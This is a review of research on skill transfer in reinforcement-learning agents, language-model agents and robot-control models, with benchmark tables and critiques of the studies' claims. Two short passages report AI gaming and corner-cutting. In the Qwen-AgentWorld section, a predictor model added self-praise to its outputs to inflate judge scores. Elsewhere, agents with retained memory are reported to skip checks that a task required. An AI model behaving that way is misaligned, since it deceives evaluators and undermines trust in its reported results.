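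The agent with earlier training learned the new goal in about 6,816 episodes, 21 per cent fewer than the roughly 8,620 an agent needed from scratch, and it ended with a higher reward. But adding the 5,000 earlier episodes brings its total to about 11,816. The agent had mastered the first goal after about 886 episodes. If the researchers had stopped there and the low-level skills had been just as useful, the total would have been about 7,702, still fewer than training from scratch, but nobody tested this. If the agent needed to learn the first goal anyway, the earlier episodes are not extra training and the full 21 per cent reduction applies.

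Training both levels together is harder because each changes the problem the other has to solve. For example, when the low-level policy improves, a goal tile that was a bad choice may become a good one. Manenti and Iannelli prove that both levels still reach their optimal values if the high-level policy learns on a slower timescale, the agent keeps trying every option, and both policies gradually settle on the actions they rate best. Freezing the skills avoids this difficulty but prevents them from improving.

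A controller that only switches among existing skills can't complete a task if the skill set lacks a necessary movement. Guo and colleagues' library, for example, has no skill for screwing a nut onto a bolt, and switching among straight insertions wouldn't tighten the nut. Fine-tuning an insertion skill might eventually produce the turning motion, but the researchers didn't try this.

### Searching for a better code

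A behavioural foundation model usually calculates its code for a new reward from labelled states, but an agent can also improve the code by practising. The policy network stays frozen, so the agent searches over at most a few hundred numbers instead of millions of weights.

One of Sikchi and colleagues' methods, LoLA, works as follows:

1. Start from the calculated code.
2. Draw several codes at random from around it, and run the policy with each one for a fixed number of steps from the same state.
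3. Score each code by the reward it collected, plus the frozen model's estimate of the reward still to come.
4. Compare each score with the average of the others, move the code towards the better ones, and repeat.

If four codes score 10, 12, 14 and 20, and each is compared with the average of the other three, the code that scored 20 is 8 above that average and the code that scored 10 is about 5.3 below it. The search therefore moves strongly towards the highest-scoring code and away from the lowest.

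After 20 episodes of practice, LoLA improved performance by about 10 per cent on 19 tasks with simpler simulated bodies and by about 40 per cent on 45 tasks with the humanoid. The frozen networks must already have contained better behaviours than the usual calculation found. The humanoid's performance rose without an initial drop, whereas full fine-tuning had destroyed its skills.

LoLA has to return the body to the same state repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible in a real setting such as a kitchen. Sikchi and colleagues' other method, ReLA, doesn't need this. It trains a small network to correct the model's value estimates, then adjusts the code to suit the corrected values. ReLA eventually made similar gains, but on one of the simpler bodies its performance fell sharply at first.

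Both methods start from a code calculated from labelled states. The method in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) needs no labelled states. Its agent starts with no information about the reward and observes it one step at a time. The agent estimates how much each feature is worth, tracks the range of values that fit the rewards seen so far, and selects the code with the highest possible return within that range. For example, a robot might know that placing a cup earns a reward between 0.9 and 1.1, and that placing a plate earns between 0 and 2. It would try a plate, because plates could be worth more. If the plate earned nothing, the range for plates would shrink and the robot would return to cups.

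On 12 tasks with three simulated bodies, this method needed only five episodes, or 5,000 steps, to match a code calculated from 50,000 labelled states. LoLA made slower progress from an uninformed starting code because it does not use the known relationship between codes and rewards. The first method can also follow a changing goal, but when a simulated walker's target speed changed gradually, the agent kept up only if it gave less weight to old observations.

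Rupf and colleagues prove that, for a version of the method that changes its code only between episodes, total regret over *n* episodes grows roughly as *d*√*n*, where *d* is the length of the code. So the average regret per episode roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The proof assumes that the model's predictions are exact and that the reward is a weighted sum of its features, apart from random noise. The method worked well in the experiments even though these conditions didn't hold exactly.

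Code search can't produce a behaviour that the frozen network lacks. It also needs informative rewards, and an agent that never reaches a goal may learn little from practice.

### Adapting through memory

In meta-learning, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In the memory-based version, also known as in-context reinforcement learning, its weights don't change on the new task. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes such a policy as π(*a* | *s*, *C*), where the context *C* is a record of the states, actions and rewards so far, and the agent's behaviour changes because this record grows.

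To train such an agent, a program draws a task, lets the agent attempt it several times without clearing its memory, and updates the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts. It then repeats this with other tasks. The agent can therefore earn more total reward by exploring in early attempts and using what it learns in later ones. Suppose one of three pairs of objects opens a door, and the agent can test one pair per attempt. Over six attempts, an agent that guesses at random each time succeeds twice on average. An agent that remembers the results finds the right pair by the third attempt and succeeds five times on average.

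The best-known large agent of this kind is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023). DeepMind trained it in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a layout, a goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touch. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

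AdA trained on sequences of one to six trials. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but AdA keeps its memory. On 1,000 unseen tasks from the same generator, extra trials improved its score in more than 80 per cent of cases, with the largest gain between the first trial and the second. In a typical task, it tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over about as many trials as human players did, although the players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores.

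Several things affected how well AdA adapted:

- Task pool. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger model benefited more.
- Model size. Performance rose as the main network grew from 6 million to 265 million weights, especially when the agent had more trials. However, a 265-million-weight agent trained entirely from scratch did worse than a much smaller one. It did better only if it first learned to copy a smaller agent.
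- Memory. A longer memory also helped most when there were more trials. An ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a running summary, failed to adapt. Networks that could look up individual past moments succeeded.
- Choice of tasks. Training on tasks near the limit of the agent's ability worked much better than drawing them at random.

Most of these comparisons used one seed per setting, which Bauer and colleagues justify by the small differences they saw between seeds.

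AdA adapted quickly after training for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play at 30 steps a second. It still failed at a task that human players could do, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training. Agents trained on at most six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. Training on up to 24 trials, with a longer memory, let agents keep improving for over half an hour.

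Meta-learning can work outside its training distribution. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a bandit experiment in which the best options at test time were the opposite of those in training, and the agent still improved as its record of the new task grew. Memorised answers would have been wrong, so the agent must have learned something about how to learn. But a bandit requires no new movements, unlike a task that requires using a tool.

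Researchers now train language models in a similar way. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains them on games such as Minesweeper and blackjack, then tests them on others, such as Mastermind and mazes, where the old strategies don't work. Memory can mislead an agent when a new task resembles an old one. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that language-model agents that retained experience didn't have to repeat their exploration, but could be more likely to skip checks that the current task needed.

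### Combining code search and meta-learning

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared code search with meta-learning in a grid where every cell has its own reward and the cells can change places. A behavioural foundation model using Rupf and colleagues' search adapted to new rewards as long as the layout stayed the same. When it trained on several layouts, it failed because it couldn't identify the current layout. The meta-learning agent handled new layouts and new rewards, but only after training on a wide variety of both.

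The hybrid MetaBFM gives the foundation model a memory network that infers the dynamics from recent experience. A separate test of this network used a simulated humanoid that copied recorded human movements under varying wind and gravity. The network reduced the average error in joint position from 132.7 to 121.5, and from 151.6 to 145.9 in conditions outside the training range.

MetaBFM's policy trains to maximise a mixture of two values:

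(1 − α) × *Q*_SF + α × *Q*_R

*Q*_SF is the value that the successor features predict for the current code. *Q*_R comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of task rewards (weight β) and an exploration bonus (weight 1 − β). The policy trains with many values of α and β, so a user can choose them after training. The agent is a meta-learner when both are 1, searches for a code when both are 0, and only explores when α is 1 and β is 0.

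In one test, a simulated walker trained on 10,000 variations of its body and the ground, always with the same reward for walking. On unseen variations, MetaBFM in its meta-learning mode walked about as well as an ordinary meta-learning agent, and better than in its code-search mode. But the ordinary agent failed to follow new rewards for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. MetaBFM's code-search mode kept improving on these goals well beyond the two episodes it had practised with in training. However, someone has to choose the mode, and they may not know in advance whether a new reward is close enough to the old ones for meta-learning to work.

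On MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-learning on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out ones in both modes. The researchers then added a simpler goal to all 50 environments, which was to reach a hidden target placed in a state the agent had visited while exploring. The code-search mode improved steadily with practice on this goal. The agent could adapt to a new goal when it already had the movements to reach it, but a few episodes were not enough to learn an unfamiliar manipulation task.

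## Do language-model agents carry skills into unfamiliar environments?

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, writes a command such as "open fridge", and reads the result. Because it acts through text, the same model can work in an online shop, a search engine or a simulated kitchen, whereas new joints or cameras can make a robot's policy unusable. But the commands, the layout of the information and the facts the agent needs still differ between environments. Practice at nesting string functions carried over in part to arithmetic puzzles, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to find out what its actions do.

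### One environment for training, five for testing

Xi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, in one environment at a time. They then tested each trained model in all five of these:

- WebShop, an online shop where the agent has to find a product that matches a request
- SearchQA, a set of questions to answer with a search engine
- TextCraft, a crafting game in the style of Minecraft
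- ALFWorld, a household with chores
- BabyAI, a grid world described in words

The training algorithm was GRPO, which is widely used for language models. The model attempts a task several times, here eight, and the program compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed and earn 1, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so they provide no training signal.

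These are the 7-billion-weight model's scores out of 100:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SearchQA | TextCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.56 | 67.00 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 28.59 |
| ALFWorld | 92.00 | 72.91 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 34.31 |
| BabyAI | 28.13 | 88.79 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 16.75 | 80.33 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 47.07 |
| TextCraft | 31.50 | 77.95 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 38.30 |
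| WebShop | 24.13 | 79.21 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 86.50 |

Training raised both models' scores in the training environment by 15 to 79 points. In the other environments, scores rose by an average of 3.32 points for the smaller model and 3.44 for the larger one. Of the larger model's 20 scores in those other environments, 15 rose and 5 fell.

Training in SearchQA raised the average score in held-out environments by 5.91 points, mostly because of gains in WebShop and BabyAI, but it lowered the score on ALFWorld's household tasks from the base model's 26.56 to 16.75.

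The largest loss came from BabyAI training, which cut the WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on the list and struggled without it. This may be part of the reason, but the smaller model also had no list in WebShop, and the same training raised its score there from 15.30 to 28.36.

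Xi and colleagues' explanation of which environments are hard to transfer to also doesn't account for the results in TextCraft. Few agents improved much in ALFWorld or SearchQA, which they attribute to strict rules about valid commands and a lack of feedback. ALFWorld, for example, answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens." But they classify TextCraft the same way as ALFWorld on all five properties they list, including these two, and nearly every agent improved in TextCraft.

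The clearest example of skill transfer is from SearchQA to WebShop. In one case, the base model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got irrelevant products. The agent trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item. An agent trained in ALFWorld hadn't learned this skill, and in SearchQA it repeated nearly identical searches until it failed.

### Difficulty and order

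Skills carried over far better between easy and hard tasks within one environment. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order gave the best overall score in five of their ten combinations of model and environment, so it is a reasonable default, though not reliably the best choice.

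They also trained the larger model in two environments in turn, for all 20 ordered pairs. Its score in the first environment fell by only about 2 points on average during the second stage. The largest drop was in TextCraft, from 80.88 to 71.63 after training in SearchQA.

In 15 of the 20 pairs, the model trained in both environments scored lower in the second than a model trained there alone. It scored higher in the other 5, and its average over all 20 pairs was 2.3 points lower. Xi and colleagues nonetheless describe its performance in the second environment as matching or exceeding that of the model trained there alone. Most of the shortfalls were small, but a model trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.59 in BabyAI, compared with 88.79 for BabyAI training alone.

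Training in WebShop or ALFWorld alone raised the BabyAI score, but training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it from the base model's 67.00 to 49.65, so the effects of two environments don't simply add up. The order of training also matters. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.63 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than agents trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI works as an easy introduction, but the reverse order did better in WebShop by 10.65 points.

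Training in all five environments one after another gave results comparable to training on a mixture of them, with some forgetting in SearchQA and ALFWorld. This is useful to a developer who can't train on everything at once, but training in all five leaves no unfamiliar environment for testing transfer.

### A study in which most scores fell

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly negative results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The four environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck).

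The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting models. They trained the first with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, but it still succeeded in only 3.1 per cent of its ScienceWorld attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, about 78 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. They trained the second with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy examples. The examples were expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and a smaller number of a model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

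These are the success rates in per cent for the model with the supervised warm-up, averaged over three seeds:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

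All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. With the other starting model, four of six scores fell, and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less.

Liu and colleagues looked for properties that might explain why some training environments did less damage than others. One is state richness, the amount of information in each observation, measured in characters. The other is planning complexity, measured by the average number of steps in an attempt, with every failure counted as 50 steps. ScienceWorld and Sokoban did the least damage. They had the longest attempts, averaging 43.5 and 44.0 steps, and had 2,851 and 3,114 characters per observation. WebShop had rich observations but short attempts. ALFWorld did the most damage and had only 1,572 characters per observation. Realism didn't seem to matter, since training on an abstract box puzzle preserved more skill at laboratory tasks than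 training on household chores did.

Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Their measure of planning complexity, the average number of steps, is also hard to separate from failure. If an agent solves a fifth of its tasks in 20 steps each and fails the rest, which count as 50 steps each, its average is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 44 steps, however little planning the tasks need. The four environments rank in the same order by average steps as by the starting model's failure rate.

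The researchers trained the model for longer in Sokoban and ScienceWorld to check whether these environments did less damage to other skills because the model had learned less in them. The gain in Sokoban rose from 35.7 to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's 60.6, but training in Sokoban still preserved other skills better than training in ALFWorld or WebShop.

### Adding irrelevant text

State richness is easier to change than planning complexity, so Liu and colleagues tested it directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the observations, such as mentions of a dusty mug in the household, advertisements in the shop or unreachable rubble outside the Sokoban grid. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

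Of 15 held-out scores, 11 improved, one didn't change and three fell. The average improvement was 2.8 points. The largest was in WebShop after Sokoban training, where the success rate rose from 15.0 to 24.8 per cent. But only one of the 15 scores ended above that of the starting model, so the extra text mainly reduced the harm that training did to performance on unseen tasks. The experiment shows that irrelevant text helps, which the researchers regard as proof that richer states cause better transfer. However, the benefit may come from practice at ignoring distractions, and longer observations full of useful detail might not have the same effect. Too much added text also made the training tasks hard to learn.

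### Warm-up and written reasoning

The supervised warm-up helped agents keep the skills it covered. After agents trained in ALFWorld, their WebShop success rate fell from 34.4 to 15.2 per cent without the warm-up and from 38.3 to 30.5 per cent with it. The paper's table on warm-up gives lower final scores for this case, but its main results and two other tables give 15.2 and 30.5. Sokoban, which the warm-up left out, showed the opposite pattern. After agents trained in WebShop, their Sokoban score rose slightly from 12.5 to 12.8 without the warm-up but fell from 14.1 to 9.0 with it.

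Written reasoning made a larger difference in some cases. Liu and colleagues normally had the agent reason step by step before each action. When they removed this step, 13 of 17 held-out scores fell. Without reasoning, the warmed-up model trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 1.0 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5 per cent with it. Removing reasoning sometimes improved scores in the training environment. In Sokoban, the gain from training rose from 35.7 to 60.7 points, while success in ALFWorld fell from 20.0 to 9.2 per cent.

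The researchers suggest that an agent trained without written reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in the training environment. But they removed reasoning from both training and testing, so some of the drop in performance may have occurred because the agent couldn't reason during the test. Testing the starting model without reasoning would show how much of the drop this explains.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

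The choice of environments can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies used ALFWorld and WebShop. These are the scores before and after training in the other environment:

| Starting model | WebShop, after ALFWorld training | ALFWorld, after WebShop training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 15.30 → 21.86 | 13.19 → 23.06 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 28.59 → 34.31 | 26.56 → 24.13 |
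| Llama with WebShop practice | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Llama with supervised warm-up | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

Three of the four Qwen scores rose and all four Llama scores fell. The model families differ in their pretraining, but also in their starting points. Both Llama models had already practised WebShop, so it was not truly held out for them, and part of their loss there came from forgetting a recently learned skill. Such forgetting can't explain the fall in ALFWorld for the Llama model that had practised only WebShop.

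The prompts also differed. Liu and colleagues listed the available actions in all four environments, and their agents' scores still fell, so reliance on these lists can't explain every case of poor transfer.

Perhaps the Qwen models learned basic habits that the Llama models already had, such as giving one valid command at a time, keeping track of what they have done and stopping when they have finished. Training in any text environment can teach these habits. The benefit to an unprepared model may outweigh some damage to its other skills, but a model that has already practised has less to gain. Neither study tested this idea. A direct test would train both model families from unprepared and prepared starting points, with identical prompts.

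### Does mathematics training help with other subjects?

Researchers had a similar disagreement in 2025 about models trained on mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 problems in different ways. One copy used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Another used supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model. These are average scores on four tests of each kind:

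| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both taught mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning more than halved the score on other language tasks. Huan and colleagues found the same general pattern in more than 20 published models. "Other reasoning" includes science, programming and planning, and the last column includes conversation and following instructions. The paper gives the second average for reinforcement learning as 60.0, but the average of the four scores is 51.0.

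Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's writing less because it trains on the model's own answers. When asked for a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning made 14 word choices that the base model would have ranked differently. The supervised model made 158, many of them words such as "wait" and "alternatively" from long mathematical solutions. But the supervised model was also copying another model's style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

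Some of the apparent transfer may have little to do with mathematics. Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, scored 10.7 on a planning test. The versions trained further all scored between 65 and 70, whichever method the researchers used. Such a uniform jump suggests that the base model often failed to answer in the required format.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Breaking Barriers* by comparing 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models, most of which had already received some training after pretraining. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Outside their training subjects, 12 of the 18 models did worse, and the changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

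In a more controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 40,000 problems from one subject at a time. Mathematics training also improved programming but harmed performance on knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. They conclude that skills carry over when subjects call for similar reasoning. Transfer also depended on the starting model. After mathematics training, their usual model lost 1.81 points outside mathematics, while a Llama model with 3 billion weights gained 1.41.

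How well pretraining covered a subject may also affect transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models on six subjects separately, with 3,000 examples of each. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on a different subject. They got meaningfully better at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables only when trained on that same subject. Results were similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Cheng and colleagues think pretraining had covered the first three subjects well, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring those skills out, whereas the models had to learn the other three.

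They chose the version of each model with the best average score over 13 test tasks. This favours versions that do well across subjects and could make transfer look better than if they had chosen using the training subject alone.

### Predicting an environment instead of acting in it

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to simulate an agent's environment. Given the history so far and the agent's latest command, the model predicts what the environment will return, such as a program's output or a page of search results. It doesn't choose actions.

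In one experiment, the team used reinforcement learning only on predictions for a computer terminal. After 100 training steps, the scores out of 100 had changed as follows:

| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal (training) | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| External tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The held-out gains are much closer to the gain in the training environment than they were in either study of acting agents. The team concludes that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. But improvements appeared in the first ten steps, which seems early for the model to have learned such facts. Some of the gain could come from learning how to present an answer, since another language model judged the predictions partly on format and completeness. During development, the team caught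 the predictor adding praise for its own output to raise its scores, and took steps to prevent this.

Better evidence comes from using a trained predictor as an agent. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict single responses, then tested it without further training on tasks that required many actions. It scored 39.6 on a set of terminal tasks, compared with 33.3 for a model that had only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. On three benchmarks from areas that the prediction training hadn't covered, the gains were 9.0, 9.7 and 11.3 points. When the model faced a mail-server error, for instance, it correctly predicted that one possible fix would fail and tried another. Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning on something else might have produced part of the improvement.

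### Newer and larger models

Several studies of small Qwen3 models report some transfer. *State2State* (2026) has agents explore an environment and then practise reaching the states they found, so people don't have to write tasks. This generally improved performance, and results in environments outside the training set were promising. In *LatentGym* (2026), models practise sequences of related tasks that share a hidden rule. They kept their advantage under unfamiliar rules in five of six environments, and training in several environments raised total reward by an average of 19 per cent compared with training in only one. *Connect the Dots* (2026) also trains models on sequences of tasks and found "a certain degree" of transfer to new domains.

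Evidence from larger models is also mostly positive, though it has fewer controls. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trained GLM 4.6 in one simulated customer-support department. The model's success rate on new tasks in that environment rose by 11.39 percentage points, and its scores on three outside benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 7.4 per cent. The researchers credit the environment's realism and variety, but they haven't yet trained the model in a simpler version, and Liu and colleagues found no advantage from realism.

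The Qwen Team also used its predictor as a practice environment for separate agents. In one case, the predictor generated fictional worlds containing facts that an agent could find only by searching. After practising there, agents were tested on real web searches. The score of an agent with 35 billion weights rose from 34.0 to 50.3, and that of an agent with 397 billion weights rose from 70.1 to 74.0. Skills can therefore carry over in a much larger model too, although the larger agent had less room to improve.

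The effect of practicing with simulated tools depended on the quality of the simulation. The smaller agent's score on one real benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5 when the predictor had no detailed instructions, but rose to 36.1 when the predictor was instructed to introduce errors and withhold some results.

Results from small models are a poor guide to how a particular training environment will affect larger models. Xi and colleagues' two models come from the same family and had nearly identical average gains, yet 6 of the 20 held-out results changed direction between them. Training in BabyAI improved the smaller model's performance in WebShop but caused the worst loss in the study for the larger model.

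## Do robot skills survive a change of task, robot or simulator?

A language model can also control a physical robot, if the commands it writes are positions for the robot's hand. Its skills then have to survive changes that don't arise in a text environment, such as a heavier arm or a drawer that tilts. How well they survive depends partly on what the skill specifies. Jaquier, Welle and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Learning in Robotics*, distinguish several levels, which the cup robot can illustrate:

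- Joint angles. A recording of every joint's angle works only on an arm of nearly the same build. On an arm with longer links, the same angles put the hand somewhere else.
- The path of the hand. If each robot has a controller that works out its own joint angles, arms of different builds can follow the same path. The path still fails if somebody puts a kettle in the way.
- The goal. A robot that knows where the cup has to go can plan its own route around the kettle, or find another grip if its hand has fewer fingers.
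- A spoken instruction, such as "fetch the cup".

Transfer gets easier towards the bottom of this list, but each level depends on the ones above it, so a robot that receives only an instruction still needs a planner, movement skills and a controller. Jaquier and colleagues suspect that harmful transfer is more common with low-level knowledge. They cite a drone that flew worse with a model of a very different drone's dynamics than with a basic controller.

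### A reasoning model that moves a robot's hand

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, chose an interface based on the pose of the robot's end effector, which is the position and orientation of its gripper. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights that accepts images, by reinforcement learning in simulation and without demonstrations. Each round of control has four steps:

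1. The model receives the camera images and the current pose of each gripper. It also has the instruction and a record of all earlier rounds.
2. It reasons in writing about what to do.
3. It writes a change for every quantity in centimetres or radians, for example to lower the right gripper by 5 centimetres and close it.
4. A calculation called inverse kinematics converts the new pose into joint angles, and the robot's own controller moves the arm until it arrives or something blocks it.

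The model never handles joint angles, so it can give the same command to an arm with six joints and an arm with seven. For a new robot, the researchers change only a description in the prompt, which lists the robot's parts and explains its axes and cameras. Somebody has to write this description and supply a good controller, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that success can depend considerably on the prompt.

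Most of the training took place in LIBERO, a benchmark with 40 simulated tasks for a one-armed robot. The model then practised two tasks in RoboDojo, a different simulator with a two-armed robot. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Test | Attempts per model | Base model | After LIBERO | After LIBERO and RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all tasks | 2,000 | 1.6 | 74.4 | – |
| LIBERO-Long, before any training on it | 500 | 0.4 | 39.0 | – |
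| RoboDojo, pick up an object | 163–200 | 10.7 | 39.9 | 71.2 |
| RoboDojo, align blocks | 163–200 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 78.8 |
| RoboLab, 120 tasks | 1,200 or more | 5.4 | 22.1 | 37.3 |
| Real two-armed robot | 30 | 0 | 23 | 60 |

The first row shows how well the model learned its training tasks, so it isn't evidence of transfer. Without this training, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 80.6 per cent on LIBERO at its highest reasoning effort.

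### How easier tasks made a harder one learnable

The base model succeeded in only 0.4 per cent of its attempts at the longer tasks in LIBERO-Long, compared with about 2 per cent in the other three parts of LIBERO. Like the text agents, the model trained with GRPO, so it learned nothing from a group of eight attempts that all failed. If attempts are independent, about 15 per cent of groups contain at least one success at the 2 per cent rate, but only about 3 per cent do at the 0.4 per cent rate.

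Tang and colleagues therefore left LIBERO-Long out of the training at first. After 148 training steps on the other three parts, the model succeeded in 39.0 per cent of LIBERO-Long attempts. If that rate applied to every task, 98 per cent of groups would contain both successes and failures. The researchers then added LIBERO-Long, and the success rate rose to 53.2 per cent.

The paper argues that reinforcement learning could hardly have taught the base model these tasks directly, but it doesn't test this. Direct training seems possible, though it would have needed a great deal of sampling. Each training step uses 128 groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. Collecting them would take about 4,000 groups at the base model's success rate and about 130 at the later rate.

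The rise from 0.4 to 39.0 per cent is the clearest result in the study. It comes from a single training run, but with 500 attempts the margin of error is only about four points either way. However, LIBERO-Long uses the same robot and simulator as the training tasks, so the result shows transfer only to longer tasks.

The trained model still relied heavily on written reasoning. At a low effort setting, it wrote about a quarter as much per round, and its success rate fell from 74.4 to 21.9 per cent on LIBERO and from 53.2 to 2.5 per cent on LIBERO-Long.

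### A new robot, then a real one

After training on LIBERO alone, the model got much better at picking up objects with RoboDojo's two-armed robot. With 163 attempts per model, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement runs from about 20 to 38 points. The gain on aligning blocks, from 13.0 to 17.0 per cent, is too small to establish that anything transferred, because the interval with 200 attempts per model runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 11.

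The results on these two tasks also overstate how well the model does on RoboDojo as a whole, because the researchers chose them for training after finding that they provided the strongest learning signal. Across all 42 tasks, the final model succeeded in 21 of 540 attempts, and 15 of those successes were on the two tasks it had practised. The base model succeeded once. In 370 attempts, the final model used up its 256,000-token context, the most text and images it can take in at once. A longer context might have helped, but the current model can't do most of these tasks.

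RoboLab gives better evidence of broad transfer, because the model had never trained on any of its 120 tasks and the researchers ran at least 1,200 attempts with each version of the model. LIBERO training raised the success rate from 5.4 to 22.1 per cent, and practice on the two RoboDojo tasks then raised it to 37.3 per cent. The second gain is notable because RoboLab uses a one-armed robot, although more LIBERO training might also have raised the rate. The final model succeeded in only 13.2 per cent of attempts on the 17 most complex tasks.

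Tang and colleagues tested the model on a real two-armed robot called YAM, which had not appeared in training, and gave the model no real-robot data. In 20 trials it had to lift an object by 10 centimetres, and in 10 it had to use a set square to push three blocks into a row. The final model succeeded in 18 of the 30 trials (95 per cent interval 42 to 75 per cent), the LIBERO-only model in 7 (12 to 41 per cent) and the base model in none (0 to 11 per cent). The training clearly helped, but so few trials give only a rough estimate of each success rate. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because each object or starting layout appeared in two trials.

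The final model had practised the same two tasks in simulation, so its result shows transfer to a new robot and the real world, but not to a new task. The LIBERO-only model had practised neither task. Six of its seven successes were in lifting objects, which fits its results in RoboDojo.

The final model failed 12 times. It exceeded the limit of 25 rounds six times, left the blocks out of line three times, knocked an object over twice and let a tennis ball roll away once. All three versions of the model knocked over the air pump in both of their trials with it.

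### New instructions in familiar scenes

LIBERO-Pro is a variant of LIBERO that changes the instructions, positions or appearance of objects. Tang and colleagues used it to compare their LIBERO-only model with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into movements. π0.5 had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task. These are the success rates in per cent:

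| Change from training | π0.5 | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| A different task in the same scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |
| Objects swap positions | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| Objects look different | 96.0 | 60.2 |

π0.5 did better whenever the movements it had copied were still right. When the task changed, it tended to carry out the one it had learned for that scene. The reasoning model lost 17 points but usually did what the new instruction asked.

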